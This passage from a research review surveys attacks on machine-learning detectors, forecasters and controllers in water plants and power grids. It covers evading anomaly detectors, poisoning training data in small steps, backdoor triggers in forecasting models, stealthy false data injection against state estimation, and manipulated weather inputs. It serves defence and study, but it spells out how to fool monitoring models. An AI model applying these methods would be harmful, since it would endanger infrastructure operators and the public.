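Another approach uses a general-purpose forecasting model that was not trained on data from the plant. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) used Google's TimesFM to predict the readings of a simulated power network. It detected replayed data and stealthy attacks at least as well as a conventional detector, and its predictions could also replace corrupted measurements. However, TimesFM is publicly available, so an attacker could run the same model and send its predictions to the detector as false readings, as Zizzo and colleagues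 did with their model.

### Whether the results apply to real plants

The tank example doesn't depend on anything specific to SWaT. Any detector that tolerates some noise and takes its readings from a source the attacker controls can miss a small error that grows. The numbers, such as how many sensors an attacker needs or how often an attack succeeds, don't reliably carry over to other systems.

One reason is that the data are old and narrow. SWaT and WADI are still among the most widely used datasets for water security, according to *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025). Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers that proposed industrial intrusion detectors and found that the papers used an average of 1.3 datasets each. They note that plant operators rarely share real data, so researchers have little choice. A method that works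 on a small water plant in Singapore may work differently in a refinery with thousands of sensors.

SWaT's attacks are also unusually easy to spot. *PATH* (2024) notes that one signal is enough to find 65% of the attack time steps. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) finds that a single interval of nearly ten hours contains about 65% of them. A detector can therefore score well by finding one long, obvious attack. *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) adds that some of the labels marking when attacks occurred are unreliable.

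A detector that does well only because the test attacks were obvious will probably do worse against a careful attacker. Invariants are also limited, because they can only check what the plant measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules extracted from SWaT's normal data caught only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks.

#### The attacker's access

The strongest reason to doubt the results is that the experiments by Erba and Zizzo assume an attacker who can change the detector's input without changing the PLC's. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study without this advantage, where the same false readings had to both fool the detector and make the controller cause damage. Its researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future behaviour.

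Real intruders may be able to get around that restriction. The Iranian-affiliated group that attacked US plants in 2026 altered both the logic in controllers and the data on operator screens. An attacker with that much control could plausibly make a controller act on the true level while reporting a false one.

Researchers have also tested attackers who know less about the system. Erba's black-box attacker needed only 16 hours of normal WADI data to reduce recall to 0.24. Chebolu and colleagues tested attackers who had to build their own copies of the models. When the copies had the same design as the originals, the attacks kept between about a third and all of their effect. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that an attacker could evade four detectors of other types without understanding the plant's physics.

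The same paper notes that fooling human operators does require such knowledge. An experienced operator might notice that a reading is absurd even when the detector does not flag it. A plant that has cut its control-room staff because it has a detector may have nobody to catch such a reading.

#### Scoring and false alarms

Researchers also disagree about how to score detectors. Many papers use point adjustment, which counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. This can be sensible because one alarm may be enough to send an operator to look. On SWaT, though, it can reward random guessing. A detector that raised alarms at random, about once every 1,000 seconds, would almost certainly raise one during the ten-hour attack interval and so get credit for detecting about 65% of all the attack time.

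Some newer work, including *PhaseNet++* (2026) and *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), scores detectors without the adjustment. This makes the scores more realistic but doesn't make them comparable across papers. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a study of corrupted training data, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) note that the ranking of detectors can change with the metric and the test procedure.

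Scoring every moment separately can instead make attacks look more successful than they are. When Erba's attacker reduced recall to 0.12, the detector still flagged about one attack time step in eight. An operator who responded to the first of those alarms might have stopped the attack. The result from Zizzo and colleagues is more worrying in this respect, because they counted an attack as hidden only if it caused no alarm.

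False alarms may matter more in practice than any of these scores. Shi and colleagues set the thresholds of five detectors so that each would flag 1% of the normal training data. On normal data from SWaT's later test period, four flagged 78% to 80% of the time steps, because the plant's normal behaviour had changed. The fifth, which derives an explicit model of the process, flagged 1.3%. Even the well-tuned detector in Erba's live trial gave two false alarms in seven hours, or about seven a day.

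If a detector sounded an alarm most of the time, control room staff would turn it off, raise its threshold or retrain it on recent data. Raising the threshold in the tank example from 0.5 to 1 cm would let an attacker move the reading more than twice as fast. Shi and colleagues tried updating only the record of each model's normal residuals, without retraining the model. This improved detection in some cases and worsened it in others. A long attack can also end up in the data used to define what is normal.

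A plant can learn more by testing its own detector than by comparing published scores. Chebolu and colleagues used Γ to choose which groups of sensors to check first, then ran a full simulated attack on each. In ten checks, they found a median of four cases where an attack succeeded without raising an alarm. Checking in random order found none, and starting with the cases closest to the alarm threshold found two. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each group affects the second model's output, also found four, so a plant could start with that.

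## Corrupted training data and tampered models

An attacker can poison a detector by getting false or mislabelled records into its training data, so that the trained model treats a later attack as normal. Such records can have the same effect when they get in by accident.

### From the sensor to the training set

An engineer building an anomaly detector for the waterworks exports a few months of readings from the historian. Someone marks the periods with faults or attacks, and a script cleans the rest for training. Each step can corrupt the data, as these invented examples illustrate.

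| Step | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and PLC | A worn sensor reads 5 cm low for months | An intruder falsifies readings, which the historian stores as genuine |
| Historian | Software fills a gap by repeating the last value | An intruder edits stored values |
| Export | Two clocks disagree, so an incident appears an hour early | An intruder alters the exported file on an office computer |
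| Labelling | Nobody noticed an incident, so its records count as normal | An insider deletes the note that marks an incident |
| Cleaning and training | A script converts units wrongly | An intruder changes the script |
| Retraining | The new data contain a fault that staff have not found | An intruder adds a small error every time |

Labelling errors are particularly harmful to anomaly detectors because attack records mislabelled as normal become part of the detector's model of normal behaviour.

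### Why plants retrain

Pumps wear, filters clog and engineers change set points, so a model trained last year may no longer fit the plant. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a study of two datasets recorded on the same testbed. The testbed had changed so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless. CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating models with new OT data, but also warn of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning".

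Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to shift what the detector accepts as normal. Suppose the detector has learned that the water level in the tank is 300 cm at 3 a.m. and raises an alarm if a reading differs by more than 5 cm. An attacker reports 296 cm every night for a month. The waterworks retrains the detector on that month's data, 296 cm becomes normal, and the attacker starts reporting 292 cm. After six retrainings, the detector accepts 276 cm as normal, a reading that would have set off the original alarm.

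The waterworks could slow this down by mixing each new month with an equal amount of data from a fixed, trusted period. If the learned level is the average of the two, it can never fall below 296 cm, however long the attacker continues. However, the detector would also adapt less to a real change. If engineers lowered the night-time level by 20 cm, the detector would learn only half the change and keep raising alarms.

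### How much contamination it takes

Ozbek and colleagues tested detectors that a plant trains once on stored data. They trained 11 kinds on normal records from SWaT, the Singapore water treatment testbed, and corrupted the training pool in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
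- Feature noise adds random errors to some normal records, with a typical size of 15% of each sensor's usual spread.

The researchers corrupted the equivalent of 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the pool and repeated each test with three random seeds, for a total of 396 runs with corrupted data and 33 with clean data. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of readings. The researchers did not corrupt the test data or the validation data, which they used to set each model's alarm threshold.

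They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LSTM-AE, a neural network that reconstructs sequences of 30 records, was the best detector on clean data. Its recall was about 0.80, and its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.881. These figures imply a precision of about 0.98, meaning that about 98% of its alarms were correct.

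| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How sparse the surrounding data are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
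| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the sensors' main joint patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram score (HBOS) | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based factor (CBLOF) | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
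| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage overall, while feature noise had little effect. At the 1% level, random injection cut the scores of LSTM-AE to about 0.440, LOF to 0.398, KNN to 0.335 and ABOD to 0.305. At their worst, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than raising an alarm on every record. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low levels, probably because it adds a narrower range of attacks, but at higher levels it caused severe losses in LOF, KNN and ABOD.

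The detectors that failed worst compare each record with its nearest neighbours. If KNN's training data include five records of a tank overflowing, a repeat of that overflow will have five close neighbours and look normal, even if hundreds of thousands of other records look nothing like it. PCA summarises how the sensors vary together across the whole pool, and 2,800 extra attack records in about 277,000 barely change that summary. An isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 records, of which two or three would be attack records at 1% contamination. LSTM-AE probably suffers because it is flexible enough to learn to reconstruct the attacks too.

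PCA can also be poisoned. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Rubinstein and others distorted PCA detectors with data designed for the purpose. PCA also missed 31% of attack records even with clean training data. Still, operators who doubt their training data may do better with PCA. If we take the scores at face value and use PCA's worst result, PCA has the higher expected F1 once the chance of 1% random contamination exceeds about one in six.

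That comparison is rough because LSTM-AE was scored on sequences and PCA on single records. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, did not design the contamination to do the most damage, tuned some detectors more than others and tried only one strength of noise. They also kept the validation data clean, which may have made the results optimistic, since a real labelling mistake could affect those data too.

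The test may also have overstated the harm from contamination, because the researchers split the records at random for every detector except LSTM-AE. One second of an attack could be injected into the training data and the next second used in the test. This is similar to a situation in which an attacker repeats an attack that the plant has already recorded as normal. A contaminated detector might still catch a new kind of attack.

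### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Earlier research studied detectors that retrain on live data. An attacker's false readings must get past the current detector before they can influence the next one, and at first this seemed to be a strong defence. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks it considered.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai then showed that poisoning could work. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector fully but controlled only one sensor, so the PLC and the detector received the same false value. The attacker moved the reading towards the value planned for the attack in steps small enough to avoid an alarm, and the detector retrained after each step. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the attacker could hide all seven SWaT attacks the researchers tested, six of them with three or fewer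 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30 at a time, the same method failed on one attack and needed 5 to 39 sequences for the others.

The results also depended heavily on the alarm threshold. The default in these tests was 0.2, though Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. With the threshold lowered to 0.1, the attacker needed more poisoned data, and some attacks failed. Such differences in settings may explain why the two papers reached opposite conclusions.

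Both papers used recorded data, which does not change in response to an attack. In a working plant, the controller responds to a false reading, other sensors register the response, and the detector may flag the attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested poisoning on a detector in a simulated chemical plant. The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict whether it would shut down too early.

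With this help, the attacker succeeded in all four scenarios, using between 4 and 11 poisoned sequences. In three, the detector raised no alarms during the final attack. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71, and the 71 came just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful. But the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the plant and detector. In a separate test on artificial signals, poisoned data designed for an autoencoder failed against a different kind of neural network in all 70 configurations.

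Kravchik and colleagues suggest running two detectors that examine sequences of different lengths. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to defeat one and 5 to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat both together.

The contamination that Ozbek and colleagues studied avoids these obstacles because it enters through a file, without first having to pass a detector. A plant could run its current detector over any new training data and remove whatever raises an alarm, but this could also remove the new normal behaviour that made retraining necessary. It could also leave little to train on, since most detectors flagged many normal records when Shi and colleagues tested them on later SWaT data.

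### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also poison a model so that it works normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then gives an output the attacker chose. This is called a backdoor. The attacker typically creates it with a small number of training examples that pair the trigger with the chosen output, according to *TimeGuard* (2026). In a model that forecasts demand, the trigger might be a slight ripple in yesterday's readings and the output a forecast that is far too low. The attacker needs access twice, first to corrupt the training and later to put the trigger into live data.

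Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, simulated such an attack on local electricity networks. Their model forecast the output of sources such as solar panels, and other software used the forecasts to run the network. On a standard 33-node test network, the backdoored model's mean squared error without the trigger was 0.050 and a clean model's was 0.046, a difference that an engineer could easily attribute to chance.

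The trigger had a much larger effect. In the task of scheduling power at minimum cost, the average cost across four test networks rose from 1.3% to 18.5% above the best possible. In the voltage-control task, the rate of voltage violations rose from 0.12% to 0.80%. Two anomaly detectors were little better than chance at spotting the poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues trained the forecasting model and the trigger together, which better fits an attack through a compromised supplier than one by an intruder who can only add records to a data historian. They acknowledge that the outcome depends on how a utility runs its network. In one case, the attack mainly raised costs if the grid could reduce electric-car charging in real time, but without that ability the software could find no safe schedule.

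An attack can also leave a gap between the trigger and the distorted part of the forecast. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, and the gap could make the cause harder to trace.

Testing a model on ordinary data is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the data do not contain the trigger. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead search the training data for the false outcomes that teach the model what to do. The model can learn from these outcomes only if they have something in common, so the defence looks for unusual patterns that recur more often than expected from the same hours on other days. It then replaces the suspect values with estimates from other sensors.

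The defence was tested on traffic, weather and electricity data. Against a well-known attack called BackTime, it reduced the trigger's effect from 0.644 to 0.013. This effect is the attack's success rate with the trigger minus its success rate without it. Across the main tests, the defence found 2,759 of the 2,765 poisoned data channels.

An attacker who knew about the defence could still beat it by poisoning a single channel. In one such test, the defence reduced the attack's effect only from 0.542 to 0.495. That is a serious weakness for a waterworks, where one false level reading may be enough to overflow a tank. The repair also relies on sensors that can stand in for one another. On a clean weather dataset with only 21 channels, the defence wrongly flagged eight, and the forecasting error rose by 4.4%. A small plant with few overlapping sensors could have the same problem.

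### Tampered models and updates from suppliers

When a plant buys its AI, the model may be poisoned before it arrives. The supplier may have started with someone else's pre-trained model. *BadTime* (2025) describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, in which triggers planted in a pre-trained model carried over when others adapted it to new tasks. BackTransfer targeted models that classify sensor data, so it could be relevant to products that diagnose machine faults.

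Further training on the plant's own clean data may not remove a trigger. When Obioma and colleagues tried this against the BackTime attack, its success rate fell only from 0.795 to 0.552. Also removing rarely used parts of the network lowered the rate to about 0.35, still more than twice the rate for the same models without the trigger.

Each update also replaces a model the plant has tested with one it has not. An engineer can compare two versions of a PLC program and see which instructions have changed. Retraining a neural network can change almost all of its weights, and comparing them does not show what the new version will do differently. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs when software opens the file, so a tampered file could compromise the computer as well as the predictions.

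CISA and its partners advise testing AI systems away from live equipment before putting them into production. They also say contracts should let the operator turn off AI features, and vendors should tell customers if they find signs that a model could give improper advice. A plant could run the old and new versions of a model on the same readings and investigate where they disagree. This would probably expose a model that had become generally worse, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial.

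The evidence for hidden triggers comes from simulations and recorded data, not from incidents at plants.

### What signatures and component lists can detect

A digital signature shows whether data have changed since someone signed them. If the historian signs each batch of readings, the waterworks can detect a later edit to an exported file. The waterworks also needs to number the batches, or an attacker could delete one undetected.

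Data can be wrong and still carry a valid signature. In the attacks by Kravchik and colleagues, the false value enters at the sensor, before the historian could sign it. In the random injection test by Ozbek and colleagues, every added record is a genuine recording from the testbed with the wrong label, so the recording's signature would still be valid. Signing the labels would reveal later tampering but not an honest labeling mistake.

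Signatures on suppliers' models have the same limit. They can show that a file is the one the supplier released, so the plant can detect tampering in transit. If an attacker poisoned the model before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid.

A provenance record lists where data came from, who exported and labelled them, what software changed them and which models used them. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If the waterworks learns in June that an intruder was in its network in March, the record shows which models were trained on data from March. Engineers can then restore an earlier version or retrain without that month's data. The record cannot reveal an intrusion that nobody has noticed, and an intruder may be able to falsify it if the plant keeps it on the same server as the data.

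A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. EU law will require makers of digital products to draw one up. CISA and its partners recommend that plants ask OT vendors for an SBOM and for details of the AI models' supply chain, such as where the models are hosted. They say an SBOM for AI should have the same minimum contents as one for other software, and point to a G7 paper that discusses additional entries for AI.

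A plant can use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product, to check for libraries with known security flaws. If the SBOM also names the product's pre-trained model, the plant can find out whether it is affected when someone discovers that the model was poisoned. Until then, the SBOM may look ordinary even if the model has a backdoor, because it lists the model without describing how it behaves.

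## Attacks on AI that forecasts demand or controls equipment

When an AI model sets a schedule or moves a machine, its errors have physical effects. These effects change the model's next readings, so an attack can continue over many cycles, and the plant may correct the error or make it worse. Most research on such attacks concerns power grids, and nearly all of it relies on simulation.

### How an error feeds back

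Suppose a learned controller at the waterworks is trained to keep the hill tank at 300 cm. Each hour, it closes half the gap between the reported level and the target. If the tank is at 300 cm and an attacker makes a single reading 20 cm too low, the controller adds 10 cm of water. The next reading is accurate and shows 310 cm, so the controller lets the level fall by 5 cm. The error keeps halving each hour and soon becomes negligible.

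If the attacker instead lowers every reading by 20 cm, the controller adds water until the reported level is 300 cm and the true level is 320 cm. The error then stops growing. To raise the water to the tank's 400 cm rim, the attacker would have to increase the false offset to 100 cm, and the extra pumping would show up on the flow meter.

Feedback can also prolong a forecasting error, because demand forecasts usually take recent demand as an input. If a forecast is so low that a utility has to cut off some customers, its meters will record less demand, and the next forecast may also be too low unless someone corrects the data.

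### State estimation and false data

A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, and some of its meters give wrong readings. It therefore uses state estimation, which combines meter readings with a model of the network to estimate the grid's condition. This typically means calculating the voltages at the buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Operators use the results to judge whether the grid could survive the loss of a line and to decide how much each generator should produce.

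In its simplified linear form, the model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z contains the meter readings, x is the unknown state, e is the measurement error, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings. A large residual, z − Hx̂, raises an alarm, as in an anomaly detector. This usually catches a broken meter, because its reading is inconsistent with the others.

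Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test has a blind spot. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual has not changed, so an attack of any size passes the test if the original readings did.

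For example, suppose one power line feeds two towns, A and B, which draw x₁ and x₂ megawatts (MW). One meter measures A's demand, another B's, and a third measures the shared line, which carries x₁ + x₂. The rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table gives readings and estimates in MW, with all three meters weighted equally.

| | Meter A | Meter B | Shared line | Estimates for A and B | Size of residual |
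|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 | 20 | 50.3 | 30.1 and 20.1 | 0.17 |
| Attacker lowers A only | 20 | 20 | 50.3 | 23.4 and 23.4 | 5.9 |
| Attacker lowers A and the shared line | 20 | 20 | 40.3 | 20.1 and 20.1 | 0.17 |

In the last row, c is (−10, 0) and a is (−10, 0, −10). The control centre underestimates A's demand by 10 MW, and the residual is the same as before the attack.

Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that, in a system with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such an attack. In the example m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough. Large grids have many more spare meters, but each reading depends on only a few unknowns, which helps the attacker. In a standard test network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one unknown by compromising 10 meters.

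The attack is harder in practice. The attacker needs to know H, which normally only the control centre has, and H changes whenever a line goes out of service. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids. An attacker can apply the same idea to the full nonlinear equations, but then also needs a good estimate of the grid's current state.

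### Learned detectors and estimators

Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise false data that pass the residual test, so an attacker may now have to fool both the test and the network. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) studied attackers who add a further small change to hide from the neural network. The paper's defence uses a pool of networks trained on different data and updates them regularly, because a change that fools one network may not fool the rest. In simulations, the pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy.

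They then combined the pool with devices that change the reactance of some power lines. Reactance affects how power divides between parallel routes. Changing it alters H, so the attacker's copy is out of date. Accuracy rose above 99%, and the grid cost slightly more to run.

Some attackers may not need H. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, simulated an attacker who trains a neural network on past measurements and uses it to generate false ones. They tested five learned detectors trained only on the older a = Hc attacks. Four had F1 scores of at least 0.989 on the older attacks and zero on the new ones. The fifth scored 0.092. The conventional residual test detected nothing.

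The false data had a different flaw: they fitted the grid model too well. A neural network tends to learn the regular patterns in its training data and leave out the random meter noise. On a 14-bus test network, the residual energy (the sum of squared residuals, each scaled by its meter's usual error) was normally about 41 but fell to about 8 under attack. The conventional test raises an alarm only above 56.9, so unusually low values pass. When Liu, Wu and Liu added an alarm for low values, the F1 score rose to about 0.97 without any training on attacks.

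The same rule kept working when the researchers added or removed power lines, as grid operators routinely do. A detector trained on raw measurements from one network layout had an F1 score of 0.750 on that layout and zero on the others.

Catching these attacks matters because the false data distorted estimates of power flow. On the most affected line, the median error was 4.9 MW, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 MW in normal operation. But an attacker who knew about the new rule might try to evade it by adding realistic noise to the false data, a case that Liu, Wu and Liu leave to future work. The rule also did much worse, with an F1 score of about 0.64, when the errors of different meters were correlated. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also notes that some earlier generated attacks did not pass even the ordinary test.

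A neural network can also replace the estimator itself, so that the control centre does not have to solve the equations again for every set of readings. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on normal data from a 118-bus test grid, with a penalty for estimates that broke the laws of power flow. They then attacked it with false readings that described a different but physically possible grid. Letting the network adjust the penalty's weight during training reduced its average error by 55% compared with a fixed weight.

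The penalty cannot fully protect the estimator, because the false readings also obey the laws of power flow. Falas and colleagues compared their network only with other neural networks, so it is unclear whether a plant would be safer with a learned estimator than with a conventional one.

### Demand forecasts

Some power stations take hours to start, so grid operators decide a day ahead which ones to run, based on a forecast of demand. The forecast depends heavily on temperature data, which utilities often get from an outside weather service. An attacker who alters that data can therefore affect which stations run without entering the utility's network.

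Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, were among the first to study attacks on models that forecast electricity demand. They trained three neural networks on Swiss demand data and assumed that the attacker didn't know the models' parameters. The attacker either trained a substitute model on historical data or queried the real one to find which changes to the temperature data affected the forecast most. Changes of up to 4°F (about 2.2°C) raised the average forecast error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

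The researchers then simulated ten weeks in which the attacker made every forecast too low. The grid had to cut off some customers on 27% of days with the first method and 31% with the second. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the simulated operator kept a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand. At a demand of 9,000 MW, the reserve would be 270 MW, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The operator also had no way to start another power station or import electricity during the day, although the widening gap between forecast and actual demand would be obvious. But the simulation ignored the limits of transmission lines, which could have made the power cuts worse.

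A grid has much less spare capacity while recovering from a blackout, and demand surges when power returns because many appliances start at once. Operators therefore reconnect customers in stages, using a forecast to decide how much demand each stage can include. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a local network that had split into four microgrids, small areas that can supply themselves. In its model, household demand in the morning begins at 2.3 times its normal level when power returns.

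The attacker altered a few entries in 72 hours of weather data, and the effects varied widely:

| Microgrid | Fewest altered entries that made the plan fail | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan did not fail | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

In a test with eight altered entries, the plan for microgrid 4 failed because actual demand was 2,844 kW, less than 1% above the forecast of 2,822 kW. Only a few of the area's power sources could adjust their output, and they could not do so quickly enough to cover the difference. The same microgrid had absorbed an error of almost the same size at an earlier stage. Chao and colleagues suggest keeping more of the adjustable sources' capacity free for later stages. Their test counts a stage as failed if the plan doesn't work exactly as scheduled. A real crew might disconnect a street or two and try again.

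An attacker could also corrupt a weather forecast before it reaches the utility. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small changes to an AI weather model's starting data to steer it towards forecasts of their choice. A utility that bought such a forecast would receive false temperatures from its usual supplier, with no sign of tampering in transit.

Newer forecasting models borrow their design from large language models, or adapt one directly, and can forecast demand with little or no training on local data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for such models that flags suspicious inputs and repairs them using a similar clean record from the same customer. Its F1 score was above 0.91 in every test, and the repairs removed up to 83% of the error in the inputs. The whole process took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within a 16-millisecond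 limit from a standard for control messages. That speed matters little for forecasting the next day's demand, but it could matter if a model controls a battery. Heatwaves also produce unusual readings, and if the defence "repaired" a genuine surge in demand, it would cause a forecasting error.

### Why a bigger forecast error may do less harm

Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by moving production to hours when they expect power to be cheap. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) uses German market data to simulate attacks on the price forecasts used to plan these schedules. The attacker knows the forecasting model and alters its inputs, which include forecasts of demand and of wind and solar power.

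One attack pushed the price forecast as far from the original as possible. The other tried to invert the day's price pattern. The first produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more.

Suppose a factory runs at whichever time the forecast price of electricity is lower, and the real price is €40 per megawatt-hour in the morning and €80 in the evening. If an attack adds €50 to both forecasts, the factory still runs in the morning, when electricity is cheaper. If an attack changes the forecasts to €65 and €55, the errors are half as large, but the factory runs in the evening and pays twice as much. A utility that judges its models only by average forecast error could therefore miss the more harmful attack.

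The losses were small as long as the attacker stayed hidden. Without an attack, flexible scheduling saved between 3.2% and 8.3% of electricity costs, depending on how much spare capacity the factory had. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook input changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation, and within that limit the factory kept about 90% of its savings. With changes five times as large, the most flexible factories saved nothing. The simulated factory always stayed within its production and storage limits, so false prices could waste money but not make it run unsafely.

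### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions based on observations such as demand and battery charge. An attacker who falsifies those observations can change the actions with no operator or scheduling software in between.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests this in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded energy data from buildings. The controller charges and discharges one building's battery, and the attacker feeds it false observations, kept close to the real ones, to try to make it increase demand on the grid. The paper concludes that threatening grid stability would take an attack on many buildings or on a very large consumer such as an industrial park. If each battery could shift demand by 5 kW, an attacker would need 20,000 of them to move 100 MW. Controlling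 that many is much more realistic if one supplier manages all the batteries through the same cloud service.

Other controllers manage equipment that belongs to the grid, so compromising one could affect many customers. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) studies a controller that regulates voltage on a local network and whose training includes attacks to make it more robust. Such training may not prepare a controller for other kinds of attack, much as the learned detectors failed on false data unlike the examples they were trained on.

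Simulators are useful for testing these controllers because each action affects the next observation. But the controllers also train in simulators, and a test in the same simulator can have the same inaccuracies as the training. For example, if a simulated battery responds instantly and the real one takes a minute, both the controller and the attack may behave differently on site.

### Cameras and robots

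Factories use cameras to find defective products and to guide robots. An attacker could try to cause errors by altering the image file, which requires access to the system, or the object itself, which may require only a sticker.

The best-known attack with measured results comes from road transport. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a neural network would read it as a speed limit sign. The attack worked in every image taken under controlled conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers had to work from many distances and angles, and a change designed for a single image usually does not. The researchers tested only the network that classifies signs, without the maps and other sensors that a self-driving car might use.

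An inspection camera on a production line may be an easier target because its distance, angle and lighting hardly change. However, the attacker would have to mark every defective part that is meant to pass. An attack on a robot that uses a camera to avoid people is more serious, because one missed detection could lead to an injury.

### Grid protections missing from the simulations

The stop sign attack was demonstrated physically, but the grid results come from standard test networks, recorded data and simulated equipment. Some of these results depend little on the simulation. The proof that a = Hc leaves the residual unchanged holds for any grid that fits the linear model, but the share of days with power cuts depends on how much reserve the researchers gave the simulated operator.

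Real grids have protective relays, which disconnect a line or transformer when their own measurements cross a limit. A false reading introduced at the control centre does not change those measurements. If bad data led an operator to overload a line, the relay would probably disconnect it before it was damaged. This protects the equipment but not necessarily the customers, because the power then moves to other lines and may overload those too. The forecasting studies by Chen, Tan and Zhang and by Chao and colleagues do not simulate relays.

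Grid operators can also check an estimate against independent measurements, update a forecast during the day and call on emergency reserves. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor note that operators could protect selected meters or verify parts of the estimate with separate high-precision sensors, but such upgrades are expensive. These protections make a large blackout from a single false forecast unlikely. They are weaker during a storm or after an earlier failure, when the operator has already used up the reserves.

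Attackers who can access a grid's controls may have no reason to mislead a model. Shi and colleagues cite the 2016 blackout in Ukraine, in which malware called Industroyer used the grid's own control protocols. False data are more useful to an attacker who can access a weather feed or a few meters but not the switches. Researchers could test what such an attacker could achieve by connecting real relays and controllers to a simulated grid, feeding false data to the AI and letting trained operators respond.

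## Language-model assistants and agents in plants

An attacker can mislead a forecasting model by changing the numbers it receives. A language model also reads text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with a sentence in a maintenance ticket. An assistant built on a language model answers questions and drafts documents. An agent also acts by calling tools, which are programs that might look up a reading or change a setting.

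### What plants use them for

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of an assistant in use. It comes from the assistant's maker, GE Vernova, which sells gas turbines and their controllers. The assistant helps engineers at two gas power plants find out why equipment tripped (shut down automatically to protect itself). When an engineer asks about an alarm, the assistant traces back through the control program to the conditions that could have triggered it. This tracing can take a senior engineer hours. The assistant can also read the alarm server and the historian, but it cannot write to the control system. It runs on a server at the plant because site rules forbid sending data out.

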